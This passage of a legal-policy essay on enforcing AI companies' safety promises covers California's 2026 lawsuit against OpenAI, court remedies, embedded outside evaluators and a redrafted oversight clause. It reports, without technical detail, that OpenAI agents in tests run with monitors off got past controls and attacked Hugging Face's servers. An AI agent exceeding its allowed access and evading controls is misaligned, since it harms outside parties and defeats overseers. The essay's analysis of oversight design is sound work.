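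In July 2023 the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI that covered the security of users' data and false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. Both inquiries were mainly about harm to people using a product. A promise about how a company handles an unreleased model is further from the FTC's usual work, because the people in danger may never have been customers.

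States have similar laws, and some have begun to use them. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Four of the ten counts are for deceptive and unfair practices and one is for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The Florida Attorney General complained mainly about ChatGPT's effects on young people and wanted to hold Altman personally liable.

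After the Hugging Face attack, fifteen states, including Florida, signed a joint letter to OpenAI arguing that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that the testing was safe. The letter isn't legally binding, but each of these states could sue.

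### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in the caption of its complaint.

The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. California alleged that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. The state argued that OpenAI had failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

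Under this part of the case, OpenAI's voluntary statements matter legally even without a trust or contract. The evidence looks fairly strong because OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its monitors were not running on the evaluations in question. The company could reply that its statements were too general to be promises about any particular test, or that they described its usual practice. The exact wording and date of each statement will therefore matter a great deal.

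A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or safe streets. The state can prove a public nuisance without showing that the company broke a promise. California argued that OpenAI's experiments endangered anyone who relied on a computer connected to the internet, and that the danger was continuing. It cited later discoveries of similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases of health information.

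Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld much of a judgment against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it thought nuisance law was the wrong way to regulate a lawful product. California's precedent is more favorable to plaintiffs, and an attack on another company's servers is easier to call an interference than the sale of a legal drug is. But OpenAI could argue that it has fixed the problem, so there is no nuisance left to remove.

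OpenAI has written that nobody instructed the agents to target Hugging Face and that the agents got past existing controls. This is a good answer to any suggestion that OpenAI intended the attack, but a weaker one to the state's main allegation, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing dangerous models in a flawed environment.

The state asked for an order to remove the danger, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Penalties under the unfair competition law are capped at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations in one case. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a judge counted OpenAI's safety claims in a similar way, the state could recover far more than SB 53 would allow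 for a single violation.

### Why the MOU might not appear in such a case

Neither the caption nor the introduction of California's complaint mentions the California MOU or charitable trust law, even though Rob Bonta had announced in October 2025 that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Thirteen months later, he wrote that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

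The caption doesn't settle which duties the state can rely on. The unfair competition law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, so California could bring in SB 53 or charity law that way. Still, there are several legal reasons why a state might prefer to build such a case on consumer protection and nuisance:

- The PBC did not sign the MOU, but it has to obey both of the laws in the caption.
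- To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, the state would need evidence of what directors considered. To prove deception, it needs OpenAI's public statements and the facts about its testing.
- The MOU sets no penalty, while the unfair competition law provides for penalties and injunctions.
- A claim that the Foundation's directors neglected their duties would invite an argument about Delaware law and how much a court should defer to them.

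If Bonta left the MOU out of the lawsuit, he might still be able to enforce it later. He reserved his other rights in the agreement, and the state has ten years to sue over a charitable trust. If OpenAI's internal records show that directors put revenue ahead of the mission, he could ask to add a claim. Waiting carries some risk, because California courts generally don't let a plaintiff split one claim between two lawsuits, and OpenAI might argue that both cases were about the same wrong.

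The choice of defendant also affects who bears the penalty. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect. A penalty on the PBC would fall mostly on other investors, since the Foundation owned only about 26% of the company after the restructuring.

### The Public Citizen suit

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits brought a much broader case in the same court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI business and both OpenAI entities as defendants. The nonprofits' lawyers include Tyler Whitmer, who helped write the audit of OpenAI's restructuring conditions.

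California accuses OpenAI of making its testing sound safer than it was. The nonprofits agree with the companies' warnings about danger and rely heavily on them. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They argue that the companies don't fully understand their systems, have no reliable way to control them, and must stop.

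The nonprofits first have to show that they can sue. Since 2004, California's unfair competition law has allowed private plaintiffs to sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's Supreme Court made this requirement easier for organizations to meet in 2023, when it allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time countering Aetna's policy. The nonprofits could make a similar argument if they diverted staff from other work to respond to the companies' conduct, but time spent preparing the lawsuit would not count.

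The nonprofits would then need a judge willing to halt development of an entire technology. California judges can decline to hear unfair competition cases that would require them to set complicated economic policy, and this one is an obvious candidate. The nonprofits might do better with a narrower request, such as an order that a company stop a particular kind of test until it has working monitors. They could also base their claim on SB 53, since California's Supreme Court has allowed private plaintiffs to base unfair competition claims on laws they could not enforce directly. The companies would object that the legislature allowed only the attorney general to seek SB 53's penalties.

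A victory could make companies less open about risk. Amodei did not have to publish an estimate of the risk, and executives who expect their warnings to appear in a complaint may stop giving them. SB 53 would still forbid companies to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to say how likely they think a catastrophe is.

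## What courts can order and how commitments could be written to bind

The usefulness of a lawsuit over a safety commitment depends on what the judge orders. Courts have several remedies against charities that break their duties, but most suit problems like missing money, which a court can still recover two years later. A company can release a model within days of finishing its tests, so a court order could come too late to prevent the release.

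### The remedies and how long they take

The table lists the main orders an attorney general could seek. The times are rough estimates because they depend on the court and on how hard the other side contests the orders.

| Remedy | What the state must prove | Usual time | Use in a dispute over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary order or preliminary injunction | A good chance of winning, and serious harm if the court waits | Days to weeks | The best available |
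| Specific performance (an order to carry out a contract) | A definite promise that money can't replace | Months, even when the court hurries | Better for staffing, reports and access |
| Removal of directors | Disloyalty, dishonesty or serious abuse of office | A year or more | Too late for this model, but could affect the next |
| Repayment | A breach and the loss it caused | Years | Very little |
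| Constructive trust (treating property as the charity's) | That someone wrongly holds property that came from the charity | Years | Very little |
| Receiver (an outsider who takes control) | Serious danger that milder orders would not prevent | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | Possible but drastic |
| Dissolution | Serious and persistent illegality | Years | None |

In California, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or two and normally holds a fuller hearing two or three weeks later. The state doesn't have to post a bond, which private plaintiffs put up as security in case the order turns out to be wrong. If a statute specifically allows an injunction and the state shows that it will probably win, the court also presumes that waiting would hurt the public more than the order would hurt the defendant. Rob Bonta could use that presumption under the unfair competition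 law. He couldn't count on it in a case based only on the California MOU, because the MOU is an agreement, not a statute.

In the summer of 2002, the trust that supports the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania planned to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. Attorney General Mike Fisher asked a court in late August to stop the sale, mainly because it could harm the town around the factory. The judge granted an injunction on 4 September, which is about as fast as such cases can move, and the trust gave up the sale two weeks later. Fisher had time to act because he had read about the plan in the newspapers and a sale of that size takes months to close. An attorney general who learns of a model's release from the company's announcement does not have that time.

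Specific performance is slower. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, Delaware's Court of Chancery set a trial for October, which lawyers considered very fast. Judges also dislike issuing orders they would have to supervise for years. A judge could order the PBC to give the safety committee the test results it had promised, but would be much less willing to order it to "develop AI safely".

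New York's case against the Donald J. Trump Foundation combined several remedies. Press reports in 2016 led the state to investigate, and Attorney General Barbara Underwood sued in June 2018, alleging that the charity had served Donald Trump's businesses and presidential campaign. The foundation's board had not met since 1999. In December 2018 the foundation agreed to dissolve under a judge's supervision. In November 2019 Justice Saliann Scarpulla ordered Trump to pay $2 million for letting his campaign control the money from a fundraiser for veterans. The state had asked for $2.8 million, but she took into account that the money had eventually reached veterans' charities. The foundation's remaining assets, about $1.8 million, also went to charity, and Trump accepted restrictions on any future work as a charity director.

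That case succeeded and took 17 months from the complaint to the final payment order. The evidence was mostly checks and emails, and nobody depended on the foundation, so closing it did little harm. New York had more trouble with the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit with millions of members. The state sued to dissolve it in 2020, but Justice Joel Cohen threw out that request in 2022 because the alleged wrongdoing had mainly hurt the organization and its members. A jury later ordered the association's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, to repay about $4.4 million. Cohen barred LaPierre from paid work there for ten years but refused to appoint a monitor, partly because it would be costly and intrusive.

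Dissolving the Foundation would be an especially odd way to hold back a model, because the Foundation's property, possibly including its Class N stock, would go to another charity while the PBC went on selling the model. A receiver could in theory take over the PBC's servers and switch the model off, but few judges would put an outsider in charge of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars when an injunction could achieve the same result. Removing directors would take even longer in Delaware, where the statute generally requires an earlier conviction or a judgment that the director was disloyal.

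### What limits an attorney general

A 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted only roughly 350 full-time staff in state charity offices nationwide. Most of their work concerns fraud, registration and fundraising, and few offices employ anyone who could interpret the results of an AI safety test. The California MOU makes the Foundation pay for outside experts only when it gives notice of a major transaction, so otherwise the state has to find the money to examine a model.

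Even specialists with good access find the evidence hard to interpret. Six METR staff worked inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explained that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. A state can subpoena documents that a company would rather keep secret, but its lawyers would then have to persuade a judge to accept one interpretation of them, perhaps at an emergency hearing lasting an afternoon. Each side would bring an expert, and a judge who couldn't tell which one was right would be inclined to leave the decision with the directors.

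Politics can push an attorney general toward enforcement or away from it. The Hershey sale was very unpopular in central Pennsylvania, and Fisher was running for governor when he stopped it. In Hawaii, Attorney General Margery Bronster spent nearly two years investigating the trustees of the Bishop Estate, a charity that was the state's largest private landowner. In April 1999 the state senate voted 14 to 11 against giving her a second term. Little more than a week later, judges removed four of the five trustees.

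OpenAI matters to California's economy much as Hershey matters to its town's. The preamble that the California Attorney General (2025) signed credits the company with thousands of jobs and "over a billion dollars of positive economic impact" for the state each year. When Attorney General Bonta's office announced the deal, it listed both safety and OpenAI's staying in California among the concessions it had won, according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's economic value didn't stop Bonta from suing in November 2026, after a serious incident, but it might discourage a successor from stopping a profitable release before anything has gone wrong.

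### The case against stricter terms

Stricter drafting could also do harm, most obviously by locking in safety measures that become outdated. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and worried that talk of auditing and verification was getting ahead of the science. If an attorney general had written the best tests of 2023 into a binding agreement, OpenAI might still be running them to comply, using time its researchers needed for better tests.

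Court orders in other industries have outlasted the conditions they were written for. From the late 1940s, court decrees restricted how the large Hollywood studios could sell films to cinemas, including by banning them from offering films only in blocks. The decrees had no end date, and a judge ended them in 2020, long after television and streaming had changed the business. The Justice Department has generally put time limits on its antitrust decrees since 1979, and courts can change a decree if the facts or the law have changed significantly.

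If strict terms bound only OpenAI, money and staff could also move to a competitor that had looser obligations and took fewer precautions. The conditions of October 2025 don't seem to have had this effect, since investors put more money into OpenAI in March 2026. But those conditions left the company a lot of discretion, and investors may react differently to a real chance of losing months of revenue.

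Finally, a San Francisco judge who blocks a model decides the matter for users in every state and most other countries, almost none of whom can vote in California. OpenAI has little basis for calling this unfair, because it agreed to the court's jurisdiction and its charity chose to work under California's supervision, but the users agreed to neither. A good federal law would deal with this better, though Congress hadn't passed one by early December 2026.

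These are good reasons to keep technical details out of a permanent agreement, or to give them an expiry date. They are weaker reasons to leave out rules about procedure, because a rule that someone independent must see the test results before a release will still make sense after the tests change.

### Court orders, monitors and automatic penalties

A consent judgment is a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so the state can enforce it without filing a new lawsuit if the company breaks it. OpenAI and the attorneys general could have asked for one in 2025. They may get another chance, because California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could settle, and a consent judgment in that case would bind the PBC directly.

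The penalties for contempt are low in California. The ordinary maximum is a $1,000 fine for each act and five days in jail, although a judge can hold someone longer to make them do something they are refusing to do. The penalty for breaking an injunction under the unfair competition law is up to $6,000 per violation, or per day if the violation continues. A settlement with OpenAI would therefore need to set its own penalties.

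The FTC has used similar orders for decades, with mixed results. In 2012 it finalized an order that required Facebook to stop deceiving users about privacy and to hire an outside assessor every two years. In 2017 the assessor, PwC, which Facebook chose and paid, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During the period PwC had examined, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had been using data from tens of millions of users without their permission. The order did not prevent this, but it allowed the FTC to obtain a $5 billion penalty in 2019, about a month of Facebook's revenue.

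The FTC has done better when it could require one large change at the start. It reviewed its merger orders from 2006 to 2012 and judged that more than 80% of those it studied had kept or restored competition. Every sale of a complete, working business succeeded. A later order failed badly. In 2015 the FTC let the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway merge if they sold 168 stores. Haggen, a chain with 18 stores, bought 146 of them and was bankrupt within the year. The attorneys general took a similar risk when they relied on a committee of four part-time directors to oversee OpenAI.

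Automatic penalties also have a precedent. In 2010 the Justice Department let Live Nation merge with Ticketmaster under a decree that barred the company from punishing concert venues for using other ticket sellers. The department later concluded that the company had repeatedly done so. In January 2020 a court extended the decree by five and a half years, appointed a monitor and added a penalty of $1 million for each violation. By 2023 the company took in more than that in revenue every half hour, and in 2024 the department sued to break it up. A penalty has to be large enough to deter violations, but California courts won't enforce a sum agreed in advance if it has no reasonable relation to the harm the parties could have expected.

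### Triggers, third parties and disclosure

A defined trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a specific action when a measurement crosses a line. Since 1991, American bank regulators have had to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels, and must normally close a bank within 90 days once its capital falls to 2% of assets. This makes it harder for regulators to delay in the hope that a failing bank will recover. But the Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that the rule had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, because capital usually falls after other signs of trouble have appeared.

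People also disagree about whether models have reached AI companies' triggers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If crossing that threshold had carried serious consequences for Anthropic, the company would have had a strong reason to insist on its own reading. A workable trigger should therefore also apply when nobody can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

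The trigger also has to come early enough in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A rule that applies only to releases would also come too late to catch such an incident.

If an attorney general won't act, a named third party with its own right to sue might. Under a conservation easement, for example, a landowner gives or sells a land trust the right to stop anyone, including later owners, from building on the land. Land trusts have a reason to enforce easements because that is their purpose, and many share an insurance scheme that covers the legal costs. But a third party may not use its right. In the Mission Health sale, Dogwood Health Trust had the right to enforce HCA's promises, but the attorney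 general was the one who sued. An organization chosen for an AI agreement would need money for lawyers and no prospect of grants or contracts from the company.

Disclosure duties cost less to enforce. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report the toxic chemicals they release, and the reported amounts fell by almost half in about a decade, though part of the drop came from changes in how companies measured them. OpenAI started something comparable in September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company would disclose cases of models behaving in ways it had not intended, and OpenAI published six reports. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can stop at any time. If the company had agreed to the same framework with Attorney General Bonta, failing to publish a required report would breach that agreement.

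Many of the most important failures will come to light only if an employee reports them. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in large cases, and has fined companies for agreements that discourage staff from contacting it. Protection against retaliation tends to come too late. Wells Fargo dismissed a manager in 2010 who had reported suspected fraud, and the Labor Department did not order the bank to reinstate him until 2017. Few AI researchers would risk their careers for a remedy that takes seven years. Letting them talk to a monitor without their managers knowing would help more.

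### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators resemble monitors, except that no court or regulator appointed them. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares three of the arrangements.

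| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, with a promise of ongoing access | Six people for four months | A six-week pilot from early December |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Redactions | Confidential information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
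| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| May say how the limits affected its work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR's terms at Anthropic have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of an earlier report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic made no redactions. Under the new terms, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research, because that evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers can't check most of its reasons.

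OpenAI's terms are narrower. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program and the choice of evaluators but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's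 part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

The rule about internal models is the most worrying limit on Transluce. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind the Hugging Face attack, so Transluce could not have published its results on that model.

The evaluators' rights to publish come from their agreements with the companies. If OpenAI blocked a report that Apollo was entitled to publish, Apollo could sue, but it would probably lose its access long before it won the case. The public and the attorneys general are not parties to the agreements, so they could not sue to enforce them. A state might still have a claim under consumer protection law if a company told the public that its evaluators could publish freely and then stopped them from publishing.

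Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The social ties seem to have mattered less so far. Less than two months later, METR published its view that Anthropic might have missed its own early warning threshold, which a captured evaluator probably wouldn't have done.

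Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes about access or redactions there too. This could have legal consequences, because the committee's directors couldn't later claim they weren't told about any alarming findings. An attorney general could also subpoena the report from the Foundation, including the parts OpenAI had removed from the public version.

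### Paragraph 11 with a trigger, a deadline, an observer and a remedy

Paragraph 11 of the California MOU authorizes the committee to halt a release but doesn't specify when the committee must consider doing so. It also requires the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but not of the committee's decisions. The version below illustrates one way the parties could have written the paragraph. Its numbers are guesses, and OpenAI would certainly bargain over them.

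> **11(a)** If any test places a model at the High level or above in the Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025, or if the tests cannot rule that out, the PBC may not release the model, or run it with its usual safeguards switched off, without the Committee's written approval. The Committee may approve a type of internal test in advance. The parties will review these levels every two years, and the court will settle any disagreement. **11(b)** The PBC will give the Committee its full test results at least 14 days before the planned release or run. The Committee will answer within 10 days, with written reasons, and send its answer to the Attorney General the same day. If the Committee does not answer, the PBC must wait. **11(c)** The Committee and the Attorney General will jointly choose an observer with no financial ties to OpenAI. The PBC will pay the observer, whom only the court may dismiss.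 The observer may read all test records, attend the Committee's meetings and speak privately with any employee, and must report a suspected breach to the Attorney General within 24 hours. **11(d)** The PBC joins this agreement, and the parties will ask the court to enter it as a judgment. If the PBC acts without approval, it must withdraw the model within 24 hours of the Attorney General's demand, and may ask for a hearing within three days. It will pay one day's average revenue for each day it is late.

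Under the trigger, a model could not be released until the committee approved it, whereas at present it is released unless the committee's four or five busy members decide to stop it. The trigger would probably apply to every new flagship model, since OpenAI has been placing models at the High level since at least February 2026. It would also have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI ran them with safeguards switched off. The committee might have approved those tests anyway, but it would have had an obvious occasion to ask whether anyone was monitoring them.

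Even if the committee takes its full ten days, the deadline leaves the attorney general four days before the release, just enough to ask a judge for a temporary order. Those four days would matter most if the PBC planned to publish a model's weights. The written reasons would also give the state evidence for enforcing the mission-only rule. But this process would delay every important model by two weeks, including some that would help people defend their computers against attack, so a real agreement would need an exception for emergencies.

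The observer would keep the attorney general informed. If the observer suspected that OpenAI had defied a halt order, the state would hear within a day instead of waiting for a quarterly meeting. Employees could speak to the observer without asking OpenAI first. OpenAI could not choose or dismiss the observer alone, so the observer would have less reason to please the company than Facebook's assessor had. The directors, not the observer, would decide whether a model was safe.

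The remedy puts the duty on the company that runs the models. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, a day's revenue is about $55 million, far more than the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. OpenAI might argue that this sum was an unenforceable penalty, and the state would answer that it roughly matched what the company would gain from each day it delayed withdrawing the model. Even if a judge reduced the sum, the duty to withdraw the model would remain. That duty would let one state official take a product offline for a few days before any judge had looked at the evidence. OpenAI would resist this more than anything else in the paragraph, and could fairly argue that a judge should approve the demand first.
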